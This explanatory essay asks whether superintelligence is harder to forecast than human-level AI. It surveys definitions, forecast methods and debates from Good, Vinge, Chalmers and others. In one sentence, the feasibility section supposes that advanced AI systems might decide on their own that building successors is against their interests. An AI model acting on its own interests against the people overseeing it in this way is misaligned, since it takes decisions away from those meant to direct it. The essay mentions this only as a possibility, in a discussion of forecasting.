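# Is superintelligence harder to forecast than human-level AI?

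## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and how the question arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since the early decades of computing, people have tried to predict when each will arrive. They also ask whether superintelligence is possible and what it could do, and many think each of these questions, including the timing, is more uncertain for superintelligence than for AGI. Others disagree. Some say AGI is the vaguer target, and some say the most advanced machine intelligence is in certain respects easier to reason about than the stages leading to it.

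### Two kinds of machine and the time between them

An AGI could do most desk jobs at a small firm about as well as ordinary staff. As a remote bookkeeper, for example, it could reconcile the accounts, answer an angry supplier, learn new tax software in a week and ask a sensible question when an invoice makes no sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the threshold for AGI at roughly this level, that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current systems are. "Human-level" therefore describes its performance on the tasks where it was last to catch up with people.

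The comparison for superintelligence is a whole pharmaceutical company rather than a bookkeeper, including its chemists, statisticians, trial designers and patent lawyers. Given the company's hardest research problem, a superintelligence would produce a better answer than all of them working together, and sooner. It could do the same for a shipbuilder or a finance ministry. A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, because it is superior only at Go. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, whereas other authors require only that it outperform the best individuals, a difference that matters a good deal when checking a forecast.

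The gap is the time between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. We can't infer its length from how long it takes to reach AGI, and an AGI might shorten it by helping with its own training. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described how human-level AI could lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. On other views, the gap lasts decades or superintelligence never arrives.

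It has become hard to say what counts as AGI, although the idea may seem firmer than superintelligence because anyone can compare a machine with humans. In HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), a Romanian news report, Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, said that the term made sense when AI systems only played chess and Go, but has lost that meaning now that systems are already fairly general. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it, while only 5.9% thought that superintelligence exists. The sample is small, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI exists even though the poll gave them a definition of it.

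### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012). Later writers took up the statistician I. J. Good's version of the idea.

Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point science would develop explosively. His cost estimates were an early forecast of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. They imply that a project that reached ordinary human ability would already be almost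 at the next stage, because going from the baby to the genius would add very little expense.

His better-known statement dropped the animals. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
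3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps follow largely from the definition. A machine that beats every human at everything also beats every human at designing machines, although it does not strictly follow that it can design something better than itself. The fourth step, the explosion, also requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going. If every round of improvement demands more research than the previous round made possible, progress continues but slows down. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably"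 come, but he did not measure how much one round helps the next. Modern models of the gap are largely attempts to measure that effect.

Good's 1965 argument has a second gap because it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, and so does not explain how anyone gets there from AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing step. According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, he argues that human-level AI will probably come from an extendible method, meaning one that engineers can push further to get more intelligent systems. Extending it would produce AI somewhat above the human level, and Good's reasoning applies from there. This step could fail for particular methods. For example, a computer copy of a human brain might work and yet offer no obvious way to make it more intelligent.

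Good also judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the next sentence, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he expected the result to transform society "in an unimaginable way". The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his date but not against his argument, because the argument concerns what happens after one exists. Good declined to guess how later machines would work, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

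### Vinge's date and Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the same distinction more sharply. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for about thirty years, always relative to the present, so he gave specific years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

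He was far less forthcoming about what would follow the event. He called it a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded", and reported that science fiction writers had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. To describe the world a month or two later, or even a day or two, he had "only analogies", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. His reason, roughly, was that lesser minds cannot foresee what greater ones will do.

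Vinge, too, conceded that the event might never happen. He described a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the human brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, before anything "woke up".

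In one essay, Vinge gives a conditional answer about whether superintelligence is possible, a 25-year range for when it will arrive, and almost nothing about what happens afterwards. A forecaster can be confident about one of these questions while having nothing to say about another. Vinge believed that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. If the gap is that short, the date of superintelligence is scarcely more uncertain than the date of AGI, and nearly all the additional uncertainty is about what the machines do next. Someone who expects a long or unpredictable gap cannot draw that conclusion.

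### How forecasters express a date

Vinge did not express his surprise as a probability. A modern forecaster would normally give a probability distribution, which spreads probability over all the years in which the event might happen. Forecasters usually report this distribution by percentiles. The median, or 50th percentile, is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which the forecaster thinks the chance has reached 10% and 90%. The further apart these two years are, the less sure the forecaster is about timing.

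Forecasters may also assign some probability to "never", which makes their other probabilities harder to interpret. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give superintelligence a 20% chance of never arriving. The middle column below shows the probability she gives to its arriving by the end of each year. The right-hand column shows the same probabilities divided by 0.8, which assumes that it arrives at some point.

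| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived | Chance, assuming that it arrives eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8% | 10% |
| 2030 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2036 | 40% | 50% |
| 2040 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2060 | 72% | 90% |
| Ever | 80% | 100% |

If she counts every outcome, her median is 2040, and she has no 90th percentile because her chance of arrival never rises above 80%. If she leaves out "never", her median is 2036 and her 90th percentile is 2060. Any of these years would be an accurate report of her forecast, so anyone comparing two forecasts first has to find out whether both include the possibility that the event never happens.

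A median also depends on what the forecaster knew at the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains why Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The milestone was the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He moved the date because new measurements showed AI systems completing longer coding tasks than he had expected. Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, but such revisions are also a reason not to treat any single year as settled. Genewein and colleagues add that when growth may be exponential or faster, small uncertainties about the rate compound so quickly that a median may tell a decision-maker very little.

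Many forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. To estimate how long a new kitchen will take, for example, a couple should ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took before they study the builder's schedule. The hard part is choosing the class. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reviews the case for scepticism about imminent superintelligence, which begins with the observation that crazy things rarely happen. That base rate comes from a very wide class, extraordinary predictions in general. Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind is at the other extreme, because its class has only one member and a single case gives no base rate.

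### Three meanings of "harder to forecast"

The claim that superintelligence is harder to forecast than AGI has three possible meanings, and people who dispute it often have different ones in mind.

"Harder to forecast" can mean that the plausible answers are more spread out. For a date, the 10th and 90th percentiles are further apart. For capabilities, the answers range from something like a very good research department to things nobody has a name for.

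"Harder to forecast" can mean that forecasters have weaker grounds for choosing a spread of possible outcomes. A casino cannot tell which of the 37 pockets the next roulette ball will land in, but it knows the odds well enough to build a business on them. A family guessing what is in a locked trunk may all agree on old letters without any evidence. The casino's forecast has a wider spread than the family's, but much better grounds.

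"Harder to forecast" can also mean that there is less chance to check the forecast. AGI forecasters have had intermediate results to learn from. Williams recounts that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of successful prediction) put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025, and anyone who had relied on their judgement about AI could adjust. Predictions about machines far beyond every human expert have had no such test, and we may learn whether some were right only when it is too late to use the lesson.

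At any step of a forecast, from defining the target to stating the final odds, superintelligence may be harder than human-level AI in one sense and no harder, or even easier, in another. Each step therefore needs to be judged in all three senses.

The question has become pressing because forecasts can now differ by about 70 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all named 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), although they gave the same chance of machines doing every task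 better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

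## Defining superintelligence so that a forecast can be checked

Part of that 70-year difference arises because one group forecast when AI would outdo top experts and the other forecast when every occupation would be automated. To check either forecast, someone will have to establish whether its event has happened.

Forecasters write resolution criteria, which state in advance what counts as the event, who decides and on what evidence. For example, "it will rain in Leeds tomorrow" might become "the gauge at the weather station will collect at least 0.2 millimetres before midnight". Without them, nobody can score the forecast. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance scores (0.2 −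 1)² = 0.64 if it arrives by then, which is poor, and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not, which is very good. If the judges in 2030 are evenly split on whether some system qualifies, they cannot tell which score she earned, so the forecast provides no evidence about her judgement.

Readers cannot dispute a claim that the singularity has arrived unless they know what "singularity" means. After Elon Musk and Sam Altman suggested that it had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He then tried several meanings, including technology growing beyond human control, people merging with machines through brain implants, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and concluded that none of these had happened. Readers can dispute each of these conclusions because Marcus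 stated the meaning he was testing.

### From adverbs to tests

The most familiar definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This conveys the idea, but anyone judging a forecast by it would have to decide how much "greatly" is and how many domains make "virtually all". Bostrom also allowed for different forms. A mind that did everything a human mind can do, only much faster, would qualify, and so might a very large group of lesser minds working together.

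Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the adverbs with percentiles in *Levels of AGI* (2024). Their "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so AI-written English essays are compared with those of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th. At the top level, which they equate with superintelligence, the system outperforms every human. A system that narrowly beat the best person at each task would get the same rating as one a thousand times better.

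The AI Futures Project's milestones continue past this point. The first that matters here, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), concerns AI research alone. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. No company has to make that choice, but a company can ask its staff about milder versions. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that OpenAI did this, and that its researchers estimated the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2.

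The next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence follows. In the version of the ladder that the Project published at the end of 2025, a superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chess can illustrate this rule because players have numerical ratings. If the median professional were rated 2,500 and the world's best player 2,850, the gap would be 350 points, and a superintelligent player would need a rating 700 points above the best player's, or 3,550. Most work has no such ratings, so it is hard to say what level of skill would be twice as far above the best diplomat as the best diplomat is above the median one.

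Genewein and colleagues set a harder test in the Google DeepMind report. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 cutoff is needed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

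This is much clearer than "greatly exceeds", but nobody will ever run the test. Testing a single problem would take 20,000 experts ten years, or 200,000 years of labour, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. Experts recruited today would also know about scientific discoveries made since 2010, which the test rules out. A judge would therefore have to guess what such a group could have achieved.

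Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that might be easier to check, in which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. Researchers could run that comparison without going back to 2010. They rejected this definition because it is stricter, possibly much stricter if people can go on adding something to very advanced AI. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would no longer matter, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

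### The Legg-Hutter score

All these definitions depend on human performance. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of the Google DeepMind report, proposed a measure in 2007 that does not. It treats intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable tasks, meaning all those that a computer program could in principle simulate. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

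Here π is the agent, which may be a person, a program or anything else that observes and acts. An environment μ is a task together with its rules for responding to the agent and giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count the most.

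Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 bits and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one would get about 0.1126 overall, while an agent that scored 0.8 and 1.0 would get only about 0.1010, because the more complex environment has so little weight. Someone who wants a machine to run a hospital might prefer the second agent. Genewein and colleagues mention that the measure could be restricted to tasks of present and future human interest, although a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees.

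The score puts AGI and superintelligence on one continuous scale. The human level has no special status on this scale, so any threshold is a convention. The score rewards breadth, so a specialist such as a Go program scores poorly. The scale also has a maximum, which a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves by definition.

No one can use the formula to test an actual machine, because the list of environments is infinite and no program can calculate K for every one of them. Suppose a program could work out the complexity of any object. A programmer could use it to search through all possible objects in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. But the search program might be only ten thousand bits long, and it would itself be a description of that object, so the object's shortest description could not exceed a million bits. The complexity-calculating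 program therefore cannot exist. Researchers can find short descriptions of particular tasks, but they generally cannot prove that no shorter one exists. K also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can alter how two agents rank. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues use the score only as background to their informal definitions.

### How TED-AI became "superintelligence in 2027"

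Lifland and colleagues announced an intelligence explosion in 2027 in the title of their 10 November 2026 update, but their forecasts are for SAR and TED-AI. The post describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions differ, because an insurer could automate its claims department with software that was only as good as its present staff, few of whom are top experts.

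Twelve days later, Tadepalli, who doubts the forecast, accurately described TED-AI as AI that matches or exceeds top experts, then wrote: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) used similar terms in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* to introduce a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. He wrote that they disagreed mainly about the chance of AI "more competent than any human expert" before 2029, and a few paragraphs later that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

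Whether this restatement is fair depends on the definition. The system considered in the table only just reaches TED-AI, so it matches the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task without surpassing them.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| AGI: as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Virtuoso AGI: 99th percentile of skilled adults | Yes |
| Top level of Morris and colleagues: outperforms every human | No, because it only equals the best |
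| Bostrom: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Not by the quality of its thinking, but possibly if it runs much faster or in very large numbers |
| AI Futures Project's ASI: twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional | No |
| Google DeepMind's ASI: beats tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | One copy does not, but a well-coordinated fleet might |

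The last row partly supports the commentators. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and a company that had one TED-AI could presumably run many. They also accept that human-expert performance across a broad set of tasks would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, lying between their definitions of AGI and ASI. But the AI Futures Project treats TED-AI and ASI as separate stages. If TED-AI arrived in late 2027 and ASI, as the Project defines it, four years later, the Project's forecast would look accurate, but anyone who had recorded it as "superintelligence in 2027" would mark it wrong. Recording it that way also hides where people agree, since a reader could accept the forecast for TED-AI and still think superintelligence is a long way off.

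### Measuring machines that outperform people

One measure of AI capability has already reached its upper limit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A result at that level is a lower bound, so the true value might be 20 hours or 200.

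METR could write longer tasks, but people would first have to do them to show how long they take. Having three experts attempt each of fifty month-long tasks would take 150 months, or more than twelve years, of skilled work before anyone tested an AI system on them. Even with better data, forecasters would not know what time horizon to look for. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which one corresponds to the full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does.

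An ordinary test cannot show which of two systems is better once both answer every question correctly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release. Test questions also leak into models' training data, which inflates the scores. Examiners can write harder questions, but normally only if some human knows the answers.

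When no answer key exists, someone has to judge the work. Suppose two AI systems each draft a plan for a country's electricity grid, and a panel of engineers prefers the first. The second plan might be worse, or it might depend on reasoning the engineers cannot follow. Seeing how a grid performs would take decades, and the country can build only one.

This problem is less severe where answers are easier to check than to produce. Chess programs can play each other, so their ratings can keep rising after they can beat every human. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check, step by step, a proof that no human could have found. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have recently generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. People still have to decide whether a theorem is valuable, but they don't need to be as good at mathematics as the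 system that proved it. We should therefore expect firm evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics long before we get it in a field like diplomacy.

Uneven ability makes the results even harder to combine. At a summit reported by NDTV, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, called AI capabilities "spiky". He thought AI models were already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but could still fall short in aspects of common sense. In an early 2026 report by HotNews.ro, the AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray said many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance is.

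A single threshold can give odd results for such a system. A system could be far better than any human at 90 tasks out of 100 and worse than the median person at the other ten. It would qualify as AGI because it can do most of the tasks, but if "virtually all" means 95, it would be neither TED-AI nor superintelligence. If one new training method then made it far better than human experts at six of the remaining ten tasks, it would become both on the same day. The date of either milestone would therefore depend on the few tasks that are hardest for AI, and would be a poor guide to how useful or dangerous the system had already become.

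### The same trouble with AGI

Much of this applies to AGI as well. The best evidence that AGI is the vaguer target comes from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The median date researchers gave for machines doing the work better and more cheaply than humans was 2047 for every task, but 2116 for every occupation.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues, whose review was largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, explain the difference by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were instructed in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps people pictured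 nurses and judges when they read "every occupation", and a list of tests when they read "every task". Whatever the reason, a change of wording that should have made no difference moved the median by 69 years, and the dates were still 56 years apart when AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. Sarma and colleagues add that asking the question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

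People often cite the 2047 figure as a forecast of AGI, but it is for a machine that beats human workers at every task, which is well past the median human at most tasks. If "human workers" includes the best ones, such a machine reaches the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which is superintelligence. A forecast labeled AGI can therefore be about superintelligence, as well as the other way around.

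People also disagree about whether AGI is still in the future. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing systems already qualified. The dispute intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation (2026) reported a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was. Both scores came from the same model on the same day, so even people who accepted the puzzles as a test of AGI could have disagreed about the result.

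In ordinary use, AGI is probably less well defined than superintelligence. Its meanings range from systems that already exist to machines that can replace every worker, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. People at least agree that superintelligence means more than matching an average worker. Even with a shared definition, Sarma and colleagues observe, people with similar training and the same data still disagree.

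Superintelligence is nevertheless harder to check, because a forecaster can make AGI precise enough to test. She can set the threshold at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, list several hundred tasks, pay people to do them and compare their results with a system's. Others may dislike her list, but they can all see whether the system passed. A definition of superintelligence must also specify the tasks and the people, and then how far the machine must surpass those people. Comparisons with humans are worst at measuring that margin. A machine that ended most disease within a year would qualify under any definition, but the forecasts for 2027 are about systems slightly better than the best experts, where the choice of definition matters a great deal.

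## Judging whether superintelligence is possible

After defining superintelligence, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that such a machine can exist. AGI has a working example, because the human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence. There is no known example of a general intellect far above that level, which is the main reason to give superintelligence a larger chance of never arriving.

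### What the human brain proves

Chalmers (2010) argued in *The Singularity* that human-level AI will arrive unless something stops people from building it. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce how a person behaves. Such an emulation, he argued, would be a human-level AI.

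Each premise has opponents. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a program could behave like a person without having a mind, but this objection doesn't affect forecasts of what a machine can do. Chalmers also considers whether human behaviour depends on something nonphysical that no machine could copy. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't rule it out.

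He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. If evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, as a critic might answer, intelligence would be harder to find, but matter would still be capable of it.

Neither argument gets as far as superintelligence, which needs four claims:

1. Matter can support human-level general intelligence.
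2. Matter can also support general intelligence far above the human level.
3. People, or AI systems that people build, can find a way to produce it.
4. Nothing, such as a war or a ban, stops them for good.

The human brain proves that matter can support human-level intelligence, but the evidence that matter can support greater intelligence is indirect. A forecast of AGI still assumes that people can find a way to build it and that nothing will stop them, but only a forecast of superintelligence assumes that intelligence can exceed the human level.

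### Room above the human level

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because they depend on the brain, which has very specific constraints. It has a limited number of cells and a small energy supply. Its signals travel slowly, its cells can fire only so often, and it takes in and puts out information at a low rate. A thinking machine would not have to fit inside a skull or run on so little energy. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the highest possible intelligence.

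Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. The table applies their list to an imaginary AI doctor.

| Advantage | What it would mean for an AI doctor |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | It reads a patient's full records and several textbooks in seconds |
| Faster internal processing | It works through a diagnosis sooner, or considers many diagnoses in parallel |
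| Larger working memory | It keeps every published trial of a drug in mind at once |
| Independence from particular hardware | It moves to a better computer when the hospital buys one |
| Exact copying | A hospital that needs 500 such doctors copies the one it has, including everything it has learned |
| Sharing of experience | When one copy sees a rare disease, all the others can learn from the case |

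Digital machines also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which uses continuous physical quantities instead of digits, could in principle need less energy. They also cite the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that exchanges data very quickly may not need such models, and so may never develop them.

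Speed in particular is easy to overrate. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. But a clerk who doesn't understand tax law won't learn it by making the same reading mistakes faster. For this reason, Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities.

Speed and copying could still be enough under some definitions, such as Google DeepMind's, which uses a comparison with tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. If a company had an AI system as good as a human expert in every field and ran 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, the copies would do 200,000 years of work in one year. They would also have modern technology, so they could well pass the test, although no copy would be more intelligent than a person. Groups of people already exceed individuals in this way, since no single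 engineer could design an airliner.

This calculation could be too generous. Copies of one mind share its blind spots, so 20,000 of them may accomplish far less than 20,000 different experts. Some steps, such as waiting for a crop to ripen, would not go any faster. Computing power seems a smaller obstacle. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the past decade's trends in chips, spending and algorithms continued for another ten years, people could run about ten billion copies of an AI system for each one they can run today. They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted.

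The feasibility of superintelligence therefore depends on its definition. If a large, fast collective of expert-level AIs counts as superintelligence, most of the doubt is about whether people can build expert-level AI. If a superintelligence has to think better than any human, making more copies does not help, and the forecaster needs a reason to expect AI that can.

### From human level to far above it

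Chalmers argues that engineers could probably extend whatever method first produces human-level AI. If the method were machine learning, for example, they could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Brain emulation is hard to extend, but he thinks emulated researchers on fast hardware could help find a method that is easier to improve.

Chalmers considers the objection that intelligence might stop at the human level. Humans might be as intelligent as any system can be. We might also be at a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse even though much better minds are possible. Or we might be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. He points out that minds can vary in a great many ways, and that designers, unlike evolution, do not have to proceed by small changes.

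Chalmers's argument that AI could go from slightly above the human level to far above it relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began, however many generations follow. Both series start with a 10% gain, so one successful round of self-improvement would not show which one we were in.

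In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the evidence for this thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

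Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively, including bottlenecks, physical constraints and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most concern speed, but one also bears on how capable AI can become. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If general intelligence behaves the same way, how capable AI becomes will depend on how many more times people can multiply computing power before they run out of money, energy or materials.

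Even so, Thorstad says that his reasons do not make such growth physically impossible. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He is arguing about superintelligence as Chalmers defined it, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI Futures Project sets a much lower threshold, based on the lead of the best humans over the median professional. A reader could therefore accept Thorstad's arguments about Chalmers's superintelligence and still expect the kind the AI Futures Project describes.

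Superintelligence might also be possible but never built. Chalmers used the term "defeater" for anything that prevents people or AI systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives, which might lead governments to ban the research or advanced AI systems to decide that creating successors was against their interests. He considered motives the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

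Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes that AI will pass the human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives three grounds for this "no human ceiling" assumption: AI is already superhuman at several tasks, it is becoming more general, and no principled argument shows why progress should stop at the level of the best humans. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3,643, against a human record of 2,882. Under the rating formula, this 761-point difference gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or 98.8%. The paper describes its evidence for the last ground as "somewhat anecdotal", since it consists mainly of having looked for a contrary argument and found none. The assumption gets some further support from the many superhuman programs that use methods very different from human ones, and so need not inherit human limits. But it holds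 only that progress on a task will not stop at the level of the best human, which is much weaker than the claim that AI will far surpass humans at virtually everything.

### Doubts about general intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, questions whether there is a fully general intelligence that machines could have more of than people do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so fitness is general in a sense, but human bodies are useless on the surface of Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. Chollet argues that human thinking also evolved to solve particular problems in a particular environment. If so, "general intelligence" is a broad skill at the tasks humans meet.

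Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 1990s that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered an earlier version of this view in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that no mind is good at every conceivable problem, but says that some are still more general than others, and illustrates this with programs that predict coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only with a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A program that uses Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads from earlier tosses, so it can learn any such frequency. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate settles at one in three, while a person spots the pattern and predicts nearly every toss. A machine could likewise find patterns that people miss.

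This seems a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is impossible. Chollet describes the brain as a specialised organ, which if anything suggests that it is far from the best design for every task. His argument is a stronger objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises across all tasks at once.

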